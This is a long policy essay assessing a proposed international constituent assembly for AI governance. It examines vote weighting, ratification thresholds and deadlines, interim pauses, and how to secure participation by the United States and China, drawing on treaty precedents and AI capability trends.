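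Adding citizens' delegates might not remove the American and Chinese governments' veto under a three-quarters majority rule either. If organisers divided the citizens' seats by population, Americans and Chinese would fill about a fifth of them and hold about 5.3% of all votes in the assembly. The two governments would need only 1.2 percentage points more to block a decision, which they could get from about a quarter of their own countries' citizen delegates. Their veto would therefore depend on how independent those delegates were.

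### One state, one vote

Most UN conferences give every state an equal vote. The rule is easy to apply, and nobody has to agree on population or economic statistics. If all 193 UN members attended, the United States, China and India would each have 0.5% of the votes. The EU's members would have 14% between them, more than under the weighted formula.

Giving every country one vote gives far too much influence to people in small countries. If a charter needs two thirds of the votes and every UN member votes, 65 states could block it, and the 65 least populous members have about 1% of the world's people. The 129 least populous, with less than a tenth of the world's people, could adopt a charter over the objections of everyone else. Such a coalition is unlikely, because small states have different interests and many depend on larger ones, but large countries would have a fair complaint if it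 happened.

Requiring two separate majorities would reduce both problems. In the EU's Council, where ministers from the member governments vote on laws, most decisions need 55% of the members, representing 65% of the EU's population. A blocking minority must also include at least four members, so three large countries can't stop a law by themselves. An AI assembly could require two thirds of the weighted votes and more than half of the states. Neither a few large states nor many very small ones could then impose a charter on the others.

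### Whether wealth should count

Under the illustrative formula, each American would count about six times as much as each Indian. The Initiative compares its plan to the early United States and ancient Athens, where, it says, only one adult in eight could vote. The comparison shows that famous democracies also began with unequal votes, but it does not justify choosing unequal votes today.

The Initiative justifies counting GDP partly by citing the gap in power between states. This reason is realistic, since rich countries would pay for much of the organisation and could easily stay away. Its other reason, that so many people are illiterate or offline, is much weaker. India has used party symbols at the polls since its first general election in 1951–52 so that people who can't read can vote. GDP is also a poor measure of literacy, because a country's income can rise quickly while its older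 citizens still can't read.

The case for weighting votes by what states contribute is stronger. Many development banks do this, and ITER, an international project to develop fusion power, gives the EU 45% of the votes and other members about 10% each. The United States and China are both members, along with Russia and India, so both superpowers have accepted weighted voting in a joint technology project. But ITER's members must agree unanimously on the budget, new members and amendments, which makes the weights less important.

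Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* takes voting by contribution much further. Members would invest in the project and vote according to their equity. The United States would hold 52% and could therefore win most decisions alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. Such a system could suit the Initiative's laboratory, where members who risked more money would have more votes. It would be much harder to defend for the safety agency, whose bans would also affect people in countries too poor to invest.

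Poorer states have long opposed weighted voting. Grouping states may be an alternative, although it was not enough to make the United States join the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining. In 1994, other states agreed that a majority in any one of four groups on the Authority's council could block a decision. The Clinton administration signed the new terms, but the full Senate never voted on them. Forethought's suggestion that the United States stayed out because other members would not accept weighted voting therefore seems too simple.

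The promise to phase out GDP would create another difficulty in Washington. If the change happened today, the American share would fall from 14.9% to 4.2%, while China's would barely move. India would gain seven percentage points and become the largest voter. American senators would notice that the rule protecting their country was only temporary.

### Votes for people who never chose their government

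Allocating votes by population treats people equally, but under the plan governments would cast most of them. China's government would receive votes for 1.4 billion people who have never chosen it in a competitive national election. A repressive government whose people disagreed with every vote it cast would still have more influence than a democratic government of a smaller country.

*On the Weights of Nations*, a theoretical study of voting in unions such as the EU, examines which voting rule gives citizens the greatest total benefit when each country elects a representative to vote for it. The best weight for a country depends on its population and on how far its people agree. If everyone in a country has similar interests, its weight should grow in proportion to its population. If people's opinions are independent of one another, supporters and opponents mostly cancel out. The expected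 margin between them then grows only with the square root of the population, and so should the country's weight. India has 4.2 times as many people as the United States, but under a square-root rule it would have only about twice as many votes.

Either way, the argument assumes that representatives vote for what people at home want, so it loses its force if a government ignores them. One could give undemocratic governments fewer votes, but someone would have to decide which governments those are, and they would then have little reason to attend. The Trustless Computing Association rejects the distinction, arguing that states the West calls undemocratic are "often comparable in levels of democraticness" with Western ones, but this is hard to accept when a government jails its opponents.

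The Campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly's *If universal membership is envisioned, what influence would non-democratic states have?* reports, more reassuringly, that most delegates would come from democratic states under various ways of dividing the seats. But the result depends on the formula and on how analysts classify India, where many of them now think democracy is in decline. With almost 18% of the world's people, India could decide which side had the majority in an assembly where voting power was based on population.

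#### Where free elections are impossible

Directly elected delegates are meant to give people a voice that their governments do not control, but the citizens who need this most live under governments that would not allow it. The AI plan requires the same electoral process everywhere, which probably conflicts with the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's openness to all states "irrespective of their political orientation".

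Guerreschi's partial answer, in 2007, was a world constituent assembly that would accept any state that promised to protect free speech, private communication and the secret ballot for the overwhelming majority of its citizens. The promise covered only global political issues, and only citizens' participation in the assembly's work. An authoritarian government might find this easier to accept than general political freedom. But candidates who debated how a global agency should restrict surveillance would soon be talking about surveillance at home, and the police would decide which speech counted as global and was therefore protected.

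If a government refused to hold a free election, the assembly could leave that country's elected seats empty. This would punish citizens for their government's behaviour, but it would be more honest than seating officials who had won a staged vote. Choosing delegates by lot would avoid a campaign that the authorities could rig, but it would not protect the delegates or their families from pressure afterwards. A secret ballot in the assembly would help protect them, but it would also stop voters in free countries from finding out how their delegates had voted.

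### Outvoting the states that matter most

A supermajority can adopt a charter against the wishes of the countries whose participation matters most. In the illustration, the United States and China have less than a third of the votes but host about nine tenths of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. The rest of the world could adopt a strict ban with a two-thirds majority without either of them. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that does not consent to it, so the ban would not cover most frontier AI development.

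Giving votes by computing power would not solve this, because the United States would have about three quarters of them and could write the charter alone. It would also reward states for building more computing power, which the charter was supposed to limit.

*Article III* of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would give the five permanent members of the UN Security Council permanent seats on a 15-member executive council, but no veto. Each council member would have one vote, and a majority could approve a surprise inspection even if all five great powers voted against it. This would make inspections much more credible, but it is also why the great powers might never accept the rule.

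*Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes, 2014) finds every major voting system unsatisfactory in some way. Posner and Sykes blame this less on great-power politics than on the difficulty of designing a rule that is both efficient and fair to minorities. They suggest quadratic voting, in which a voter can cast several votes on one question, but the number of credits required rises with the square of the number of votes. With 100 credits, a delegation could cast one vote on each of 100 clauses or ten votes on a single clause. A government could therefore cast many votes against a clause it found intolerable without having a veto over everything else.

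Posner and Sykes concede that quadratic voting may be too unusual for states to adopt. Alliances could also exploit it. If each of the EU's 27 members spent one credit, together they would cast 27 votes, while a single country spending 27 credits could cast only five.

A simpler solution is to use different voting rules for different parts of the charter. Two thirds of the weighted votes would be enough to approve the laboratory, which could begin with whichever states wanted it. The ban should also require the separate consent of the countries where developers train frontier systems. That would give the United States and China a veto over it, contrary to the campaign's aims. But both can already refuse to ratify, and a formal veto would force them to state their objections while delegates could still change the text.

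## Ratification thresholds and deadlines

Delegates decide in the charter's entry-into-force clause how many states must ratify the charter before it binds anyone. A low threshold lets the organisation start early but may leave it without the members it needs, while a high threshold ensures it has those members but means it may never start.

Guerreschi and Savio would make the charter binding once 65% of the participating states had ratified it, citing the US Constitution as their model. The Constitution required nine of the thirteen states, and a 65% rule would have required the same number, since eight is only 62%. But the first nine states to ratify had roughly three fifths of the American population. For an AI charter, ratification by 65% of states would guarantee a much smaller share of the population.

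If 50 states take part, a 65% threshold requires 33 ratifications. The charter could therefore enter into force without the United States, China or the few other countries with large AI supercomputers, and it would then cover almost none of the world's frontier computing. The American Enterprise Institute's *Towards consensus on AI science and governance* similarly predicts that UN resolutions on AI will be "effectively impotent" if the United States or China pulls back.

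The rule also fits badly with the campaign's plan for the assembly, where a state's votes depend on its population and GDP. Ratifications would all count equally, so the 18 smallest of the 50 states could stop a charter from taking effect even if all the others had ratified it. The delegates would also have to fix the number of participating states on the day of adoption. Otherwise, states that joined later could increase the number of ratifications required, which would be 39 with 60 participants.

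### Counting something other than states

| Threshold | Example | What it guarantees | Who can hold it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of participating states | 65%, in the campaign's plan | A minimum number of members | Just over a third of the states, however small |
| Share of population or GDP | Half of each, the campaign's condition for setting a date | Large members | A few big countries or blocs |
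| Share of the regulated activity | Two thirds of the consumption of listed chemicals, in the Montreal Protocol | Members that cause most of the problem | The largest users or producers |
| Named states | 44 states, in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Every state on the list | Any one state on the list |

GDP is a poor substitute for computing power, since the other countries could narrowly meet a threshold of one half without the United States and China. A threshold that required both would have to be above 83%, the share of output produced outside China. The European Union's members produce nearly 18%, so together they could then block the charter too. Population works even worse as a measure, because a threshold would have to be about 96% to require the United States.

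Delegates could instead base the threshold on countries' shares of the activity they want to regulate. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55 ratifications, including industrial countries that together produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. When the United States, with 36%, pulled out in 2001, the protocol could no longer take effect without Russia, which had 17%. Russia ratified in late 2004, a few months after the EU had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. A threshold of this kind helps ensure that the countries most involved in the activity take part, but it also lets them demand concessions in return for ratifying.

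For AI, the equivalent would be a share of computing power. The United States has about 75% of it and China about 15%, so a threshold of 86% would require both to ratify, but no other country. In practice this would be the same as naming the two countries in the treaty, except that the required countries could change if others caught up. Governments would first have to agree on how to measure computing power, and on whether an American company's data centre in the Gulf counts as American.

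### Two treaties with named lists

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force after thirty years because some of the states that must ratify it have not done so. India blocked consensus on the text in 1996, so the treaty's supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote that September. The treaty takes effect 180 days after every state in its Annex 2 has ratified it (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, 2026). The annex names 44 states that had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. By September 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it (Council on Foreign Relations, *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*).

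Nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing. Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* lists China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States, which have signed, and India, North Korea and Pakistan, which have not. Russia had ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023, so the list can also grow. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, noted around 2010 that several of the missing states had linked their decision to that of the United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Supporters have held conferences since 1999 to speed up ratification, but the final declaration in the CTBTO's *Report of the Conference* (2025) still calls the prospect of entry into force "unclear".

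Under a 65% rule, the treaty would have taken effect long ago, since 95% of its signatories have ratified it. Britain and France would be legally bound, but the United States, Russia and China would not. Members could also have ordered the treaty's on-site inspections, which are unavailable until it is in force.

The UN Charter also required ratification by specific countries, namely the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, as well as by a majority of the other signatories. The Soviet Union was the last of the five to deposit its ratification, on 24 October 1945, and the Charter took effect that day, less than four months after it was signed.

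Part of the difference comes from the length of the lists. If each named state independently had a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance of all of them ratifying would be 0.95⁵, or 77%, for the list of five and 0.95⁴⁴, or 10%, for the list of 44. These figures are only illustrative, because real governments watch one another and their decisions aren't independent, but each added name still lowers the chance that every named state ratifies.

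The more important difference is that each of the five powers had secured a veto in the Security Council and wanted the organisation to exist, whereas India had rejected the test ban before the General Assembly voted. Negotiators required India's ratification anyway, because other nuclear powers did not want to give up testing while India remained free to continue. Their concern was reasonable, since India and Pakistan both tested bombs in 1998. But the requirement let India keep the treaty from taking effect without giving it any reason to join. An AI charter that required ratification by the United States and China would be more like the UN Charter if both governments had approved the text, and more like the test ban if an assembly had outvoted them.

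A low threshold avoids this trap, but it lets a treaty take effect while binding few countries. The Council of Europe's AI treaty needs only five ratifications, and *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, by the Berlin research institute GPPi, concludes that the treaty's value will depend on whether countries outside Europe ratify it.

### When the time limit runs out

To address slow ratification, the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative promises "a set time limit for ratification", but it does not specify how long the limit is or what happens when it expires. The second omission is more serious because the consequences of expiry determine who gains by waiting.

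The text could lapse if too few countries ratify it by the deadline. Congress has set such deadlines for many proposed amendments to the US Constitution. It sent the Equal Rights Amendment to the states in 1972 with a seven-year limit and later extended the limit to 1982, but only 35 of the required 38 states ratified in time. Three more have ratified since 2017, and supporters still dispute whether the deadline counts. The threat of a lapse gives supporters a strong reason to hurry and opponents an equally strong reason to do nothing. If every country on a named list also had to ratify, any one of them could block the charter by not acting. A government that wanted better terms would have the most leverage in the final weeks before the deadline.

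If the charter instead took effect for those who had ratified, whatever their number, no government could block it by delaying. A government that ratified late would miss the first decisions, such as who runs the agency and where the laboratory goes, so states would have a good reason to join the laboratory early. The campaign could strengthen that reason by giving its promised early advantages to the first states that ratify, rather than to those that join the preparatory talks, which requires very little of a government. The ban, however, would give states a reason to wait. A country that stayed out could keep training frontier systems while its rivals stopped, and it would gain more from each further month of delay.

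The remaining possibility is provisional application, in which states follow some or all of a treaty before it enters into force. If this began when the ratification deadline expired, a government that disliked the treaty's obligations would have to refuse them openly instead of just missing the deadline. But states that already enjoy a treaty's benefits may never bother to ratify it. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade began provisionally in January 1948, as a stopgap until states founded an International Trade Organization. The United States never ratified that organisation's charter, and the agreement was applied provisionally for 47 years.

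The best combination is probably to let the laboratory start with whoever has ratified, as long as they contribute enough money, and to apply parts of the ban provisionally while the leading powers decide. The charter should also specify who may extend the deadline, to avoid a dispute like the one over the Equal Rights Amendment's deadline.

### What a delay costs in AI progress

How long the limit should be depends on how fast AI is changing. One measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate held, horizons would grow in *t* months by a factor of

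2^(*t* / 3.6)

The table applies this formula to a one-month delay and to three founding texts, rounding their waiting times to whole months.

| Delay | Dates | Months | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | | 1 | 1.2-fold |
| UN Charter, signing to entry into force | 26 June to 24 October 1945 | 4 | 2.2-fold |
| US Constitution, signing to ninth ratification | 17 September 1787 to 21 June 1788 | 9 | 5.7-fold |
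| Rome Statute, adoption to entry into force | 17 July 1998 to 1 July 2002 | 48 | About 10,000-fold |

The figure for the Rome Statute is an extrapolation, not a forecast. The best public models now reach tasks of up to 27 hours, and 10,000 times that is 270,000 hours, or about 135 years of full-time work. No evaluator has a task of that length. For the Test-Ban Treaty's thirty years, the formula gives 100 doublings, which multiplies task length by a meaningless 31-digit number.

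Small errors in the doubling time also compound. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% however he treated uncertainty about human working times. An error of 10% either way matters little over four months, when it puts growth between 2.0-fold and 2.4-fold, but over four years it gives anything from about 4,500-fold to 29,000-fold. With the seven-month doubling time that METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports for 2019 to 2025, growth over four years would be only about 116-fold.

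It is also unclear what a very long horizon would mean. METR (2026) warned in January that speculation about horizons of months or years is "fraught", partly because its tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months require collaboration. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

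Benchmarks may also overstate what models can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's tasks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a January prediction that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, Cotra already considered her forecasts for software much too conservative.

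The shorter delays in the table are therefore the useful ones, because people have observed the trend over periods of that length. Even during a nine-month delay, AI systems would change noticeably. Any limits on the size of training runs would also go out of date as algorithms improved, so the delegates should let a preparatory body update them before the charter takes effect.

### Whether a short deadline is fair

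One objection to a short limit is that it favours governments with many lawyers. A large foreign ministry can study a long treaty in weeks, while a small one may have only a handful of people to handle all its treaties. Haste also produces bad drafting, as Singapore complained after the Rome conference.

Drafting and ratification need separate deadlines. The ratification period starts when the text is finished, so limiting it can't make the text worse. Delegates could give themselves longer to write and still limit the time for ratification. MacAskill's plan limits drafting but not ratification, so it is more open to the objection that a deadline lowers the quality of the text.

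Small states are also often quick to ratify. Fiji was the first to ratify the Test-Ban Treaty, within weeks of its opening for signature, and Senegal, Trinidad and Tobago and San Marino were the first three to ratify the Rome Statute. France and Germany took longer because they had to amend their constitutions. Speed seems to depend more on a country's procedures than on the size of its legal staff. In Switzerland, where the campaign wants to hold the assembly, citizens have 100 days to demand a referendum on an important treaty, so a four-month limit would be almost impossible to meet.

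A small government may ratify early because it trusts its allies or wants access to the laboratory, without having worked out what the inspection clauses require. A shared legal office, funded by the richer participants but answerable to the smaller ones, would help more than a few extra months to ratify. It could translate the text, draft model laws and advise delegations during the negotiations, while they can still change the terms.

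Allowing more time for public involvement is harder. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* supports a global deliberative process in as many countries as possible if there are a few years to spare, but expresses doubt that there are.

A limit of about eighteen months would be a reasonable compromise. It is twice as long as the US Constitution needed for ratification and slightly longer than the Montreal Protocol took to enter into force, and it would give most parliaments time to debate the text. But at the current rate measured by METR, the length of tasks AI can complete would double five times in eighteen months, a 32-fold increase. Any deadline that gives parliaments enough time would also allow the technology to advance too far, so states would need some protection in the meantime.

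### Provisional application and interim pauses

Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states may apply all or part of a treaty provisionally, as early as the day of signature, if the text provides for this or they agree to it in some other way. Unless they have agreed otherwise, a state can stop at any time by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party.

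Provisional application can have serious legal consequences. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994, applied it provisionally and never ratified it. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos for breaching the treaty. Legislators have reason to dislike a procedure that can create such debts without their consent, and governments usually limit provisional application to what existing law allows. Many rules of the 1948 trade agreement, for instance, applied only where they did not conflict with existing legislation.

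Most of an AI ban would probably exceed those limits, because a government cannot gain the legal power to license training runs just by signing a treaty. But governments could start preparing by reporting their own large computing clusters, sharing information about dangerous incidents and paying for an inspectorate to hire and train its staff.

The Test-Ban Treaty is the best evidence that such preparations are worthwhile. A preparatory commission has built a worldwide network to detect nuclear explosions, with 307 certified facilities by the CTBTO's 2025 count, and states already send it data provisionally. The network detected North Korea's tests. However, funding problems now threaten the monitoring, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

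States have also mostly refrained from nuclear testing, even though they are not legally bound to. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that North Korea is the only country to have exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in 2017. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states’ refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reports that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, though by September 2026 the United States had not done so. An informal pause can evidently last for decades, but it depends on each leader's continued restraint.

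A pause on frontier training would be harder to maintain. The leading nuclear powers had already tested hundreds of bombs and lost little by stopping, whereas AI companies would give up revenue every month. Cheating would also be harder to detect. MacAskill's month-long pause might last despite this, but it would end with the drafting, before ratification began.

A longer pause would have to be narrower. For example, the governments of the main AI developers' home countries could promise to permit no training runs above a set size until the ratification deadline. The pause should end on a fixed date, because if it lasted until the charter entered into force, a country that was behind could delay ratifying to hold the leader back while it caught up on research. With a fixed date, every government would know that further delay would restart the race.

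## What to do if the United States or China stays out

The most common objection to an assembly is that the countries it needs most would stay away. Deadlines and interim pauses put little pressure on a government that never joins. Under Articles 34 and 35 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty gives a state no rights or duties without its consent, and the state must accept any duty expressly in writing. The United States never ratified the Convention, but it accepts the consent rule, which is much older, as customary law.

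The main exception is the UN Security Council, whose binding decisions apply to every UN member. In Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, the Council ordered all states to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists, and no legislature had to ratify the order first. But the United States and China can each veto such a resolution, so the Council could never impose AI rules on either power against its will. It could impose them on the rest of the world if both powers and the other permanent members agreed.

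The United States and China host about 75% and 15% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers and build most of the leading models. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. A ban on dangerous frontier training would therefore require these two countries to give up far more than any others, while a country such as Uruguay could ratify one without cancelling any training runs.

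The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative nevertheless hopes that both powers will eventually join. It expects AI to create so much wealth that states will have less reason to hoard it, but more wealth would not settle the military rivalry, where one side's advantage is the other's loss. It also asks how the United States could oppose a process copied from the one that produced its own constitution, but American governments have opposed many foreign institutions that resembled their own, including the International Criminal Court. The initiative has better evidence in a survey in which 77% of American voters supported an international AI treaty, though voters who like the idea of a treaty may not want foreign delegates to outvote their government.

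### Suspending whichever power joins first

The Initiative's most original answer is to suspend whichever of the United States and China joins first until the other joins too. Neither would then have to limit its AI development while its rival moved ahead.

A simple calculation shows why this could work. Suppose a government values restraint by both powers at 3, a continued race at 2, and restraint on its own side alone at 0. It thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will join. Under an ordinary treaty, which binds each power as soon as it joins, joining is worth 3*p*. Staying out is worth at least 2, so the government should join only if *p* is above two thirds. Under the suspension rule, a power that joins alone can go on racing, and joining is worth

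3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

That is more than 2 whenever there is any chance that the rival will join. The rule also removes the temptation to stay out and profit from the rival's restraint, because staying out releases the rival from the ban.

The numbers are invented, but the result holds for any government that prefers joint restraint to a joint race, provided that suspension lifts a member's duties as well as its votes. The Initiative refers only to suspending "participation". If a suspended member still had to obey the ban, it would be in the position it feared. If it were also excluded while others wrote the charter, it would have a good reason not to go first. A better rule would suspend a member's duties and votes but let its delegates speak.

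A drawback of the rule is that each power could keep the other out by doing nothing. China already has its own AI organisation in Shanghai and might be content to leave the United States suspended indefinitely. The rule also doesn't help after both have joined, when each would still worry about secret training runs. And no rule about the order of joining will persuade a government that expects to win the race and values winning above joint restraint.

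### Early rewards, shared technology and an open door

The Initiative also promises "significant temporary economic and voting advantages" to early members and to superpowers. Access to a shared laboratory could be valuable to a small country, but the United States already has better laboratories than the organisation could build for years. Extra votes matter little to a government that can avoid every decision by staying out. Superpowers would also get the advantages whenever they joined, so they would have no reason to hurry. The organisation could threaten to withdraw the offer after a year, but the threat would not be credible because everyone would know that it still badly needed the superpowers to join.

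The laboratory and its supply chain are supposed to provide harder leverage, through "mutual dependency" with the AI superpowers. Some countries do have such leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips, and South Korean firms supply much of the specialised memory. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, criticises a US-China agreement scenario for treating such countries as a side issue. He expects them to bargain over security guarantees, exemptions and access to technology.

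The countries that supply chips and chip-making equipment would find it hard to use this leverage against Washington. ASML's machines contain American parts, and Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American military support. The Netherlands and Japan have already restricted sales of chip-making equipment to China under American pressure. A coalition that included these countries could put pressure on Beijing more easily than on Washington, so China would have reason to doubt that the assembly was neutral.

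China's experience also suggests that supply cut-offs become less effective over time. The US Commerce Department tightened its controls again on 16 November 2026, and the new limits cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says that Chinese companies order few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they are allowed to buy, while China builds its own industry. He thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". Bessent has an interest in showing that the controls work, but if he is right, a cut-off can hold a country back for years and also push it to do without foreign suppliers.

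Every proposal should keep membership open, since doing so has no downside, but it is a weak strategy. France and China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature, and by then each had a full arsenal that the treaty allowed it to keep. Their joining still strengthened the treaty, but a ban meant to stop anyone from building an uncontrollable system would fail if the leading developers joined only after building one.

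### Whether the others could compete or restrain

The world outside the United States and China would have only about a tenth of all computing power, spread across many countries. Money would not be the main obstacle, since 0.1% of each of these countries' GDP would add up to more than OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026.

A coalition without the United States or China would have more trouble getting chips, experienced researchers and access to the best existing models. If it relied on American technology, it could lose access within days. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes a recent example. Anthropic released its model Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the US government restricted foreign access to it and to the more capable Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public altogether. The government later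 lifted the restriction on Fable but, as of mid-July, still limited Mythos to approved American users.

With steady funding, the coalition could probably build good systems some way behind the frontier. That would give its members a fallback if Washington cut them off, and more influence in later talks. It would also add a third competitor to a race that the charter was meant to slow.

The coalition might have more success if its members refused to buy AI from any company that trained systems above the charter's limits. American companies have promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing and could not easily give up customers in more than half of the world economy. The Montreal Protocol similarly restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that had not joined.

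But the largest producers of those chemicals had helped write that treaty, and the United States was one of its main supporters. An AI boycott would start without the main producers and would hurt its own members, whose companies would lose the best tools while competitors elsewhere kept them. Washington could also retaliate with tariffs. And a company can lose control of a system before selling it, so a boycott would work only if the threat of lost sales stopped companies from training such systems.

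If China joined without the United States, the coalition would have about a quarter of the computing power. It would then have to suspend China under the Initiative's rule.

### What a front-runner gains by agreeing

In his Forethought note, MacAskill considers the same problem for his US-led convention, which is that a country in the lead could gain all the power by charging ahead and so would have little incentive to pause. He replies that an agreement would protect the leader from rivals who might otherwise steal its models, interrupt its supply chain or attack before its lead became decisive. He calls this protection alone "a strong reason" for the United States to like the plan.

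American officials draw the opposite conclusion from the danger of foreign AI. Bessent argues that keeping the technological lead is the best defence against Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. His argument is stronger for cyberattacks than for theft, since a longer lead makes the leader's models more worth stealing. A military attack seems much less likely than theft, because both countries have nuclear weapons. MacAskill's argument is therefore strongest on theft, but American companies could reduce that danger with better security, without a treaty.

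He also expects political leaders to feel uneasy about an intelligence explosion, because they are already at the top of their countries and such rapid change might remove them. This fear could affect Xi as much as Trump, and a treaty might appeal to them even if it made neither country richer. But a frightened leader might also try to control the technology personally, which would make international inspectors unwelcome.

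MacAskill's third reason is that leaders also act on ideology and would give up little compared with the enormous wealth to come. That argument fits his own plan better than a constituent assembly, because his plan would leave the United States in charge. In an assembly, an American president could lose votes on the charter and so would risk much more.

Even a leader who signed the treaties might later ignore them. MacAskill concedes that the United States could soon have all the power anyway. He replies that it might choose to honour the treaties, or that they could include guarantees, such as a requirement to develop further AI through an international collaboration. Such guarantees would be sounder than relying on goodwill, provided the collaboration starts early and gives foreign governments some physical control over its computers.

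He also mentions pressure from inside the leading country. Machine-learning researchers could form a "Union of Concerned Computer Scientists" and promise to stop work after the threshold if the United States broke its commitment to pause. A strike by a few hundred key people would once have been a serious threat, but the threat weakens as AI takes over more of the research. According to METR's evidence, AI is already doing this at Anthropic, so researchers who want to use this leverage should organise before the threshold.

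### Ratification in Washington

Even a willing president would need Congress for most of what the charter would require. The US Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so 34 can block one if all 100 vote. Neither party has held two thirds of the seats since the 1960s. The Heritage Foundation's *Treaty Clause* traces the rule partly to a dispute with Spain under the Articles of Confederation. Northern states wanted a trade treaty that would have given up American claims to use the Mississippi, and the South could block it only because treaties needed the approval of nine of the thirteen states. The framers kept a high threshold so that no region could bargain away another's interests. Senators from states that depend on data centres might likewise use it to block the charter.

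Presidents have three ways to avoid the two-thirds vote:

| Route | Who approves | Precedents | Difficulty for an AI charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement under an earlier treaty | The Senate, in advance | Many routine agreements | No suitable AI treaty exists |
| Agreement with Congress | A majority in both houses | NAFTA and the World Trade Organization | Congress has used it mainly for trade |
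| President acting alone | Nobody else | Recognition of governments, settlement of claims | Uncertain scope, and little power over private companies |

An agreement approved by Congress is the most promising of these for a charter. Governments would need a domestic law to license training runs anyway, and Congress could approve the charter in the same bill. Ending debate in the Senate would normally take 60 votes, which is still easier than getting the 67 needed for a treaty. But Heritage points out that presidents have submitted the most important arms-control agreements to the Senate as treaties, and that after the Senate rejected the test-ban treaty, nobody thought it could be approved another way. Senators would probably insist that an AI ban also be submitted as a treaty.

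A president acting alone could commit the armed forces to certain limits or share warnings with Beijing, but the next president could reverse either decision. The United States entered the Paris climate agreement under Obama without a Senate vote, left under Trump, returned under Biden and left again under Trump.

Senate approval would make a charter more durable, but less than one might expect. In modern practice, a president can withdraw from a treaty without congressional approval if its terms allow withdrawal, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Congress can also pass a later statute that overrides a treaty in domestic law. Other governments would therefore be wise to ask for chips, money or shared control of facilities along with an American signature.

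### Enforcement in Beijing

China's leaders can get a treaty ratified much more easily, but foreigners would have more reason to doubt its enforcement, because no Chinese regulator is independent of the Communist Party. In 2020 the authorities stopped a huge share offering by the financial company Ant Group days after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised financial regulation. Chinese regulators can evidently restrain a powerful company when the leadership wants them to, but enforcing an AI treaty would require them to do so even when the leadership did not want it.

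Local officials may also protect companies that bring growth and prestige. During China's campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, local authorities in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and interfered with monitors until the central government sent its own inspection teams. A provincial government might protect a leading AI laboratory in similar ways.

The same history suggests a partial remedy, in which international inspectors could work with a central Chinese agency and bypass the provinces, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency works with national nuclear authorities in China. The precedent is weak because China, as a recognised nuclear power, decides which civilian facilities it offers for inspection, while an AI agency would also have to see military-linked data centres. Friedman doubts that China is well suited to such disclosure, or to outside limits on the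 Party's discretion. The American government might not welcome foreign inspectors at military sites either.

### Where the two governments stand

The United States and China are at least talking about AI. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on it. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese spokesman called the two countries "leading AI powers" that needed to improve the governance of AI together. The two governments held the first session in the United States in September, as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

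Xi's visit to Washington went ahead, ending on 25 September. AsiaOne's *China, US agree to $38b tariff cut, AI dialogue during Xi visit* (2026) reports that the two sides set another round of AI talks for November and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They announced no limits on training and no inspections. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

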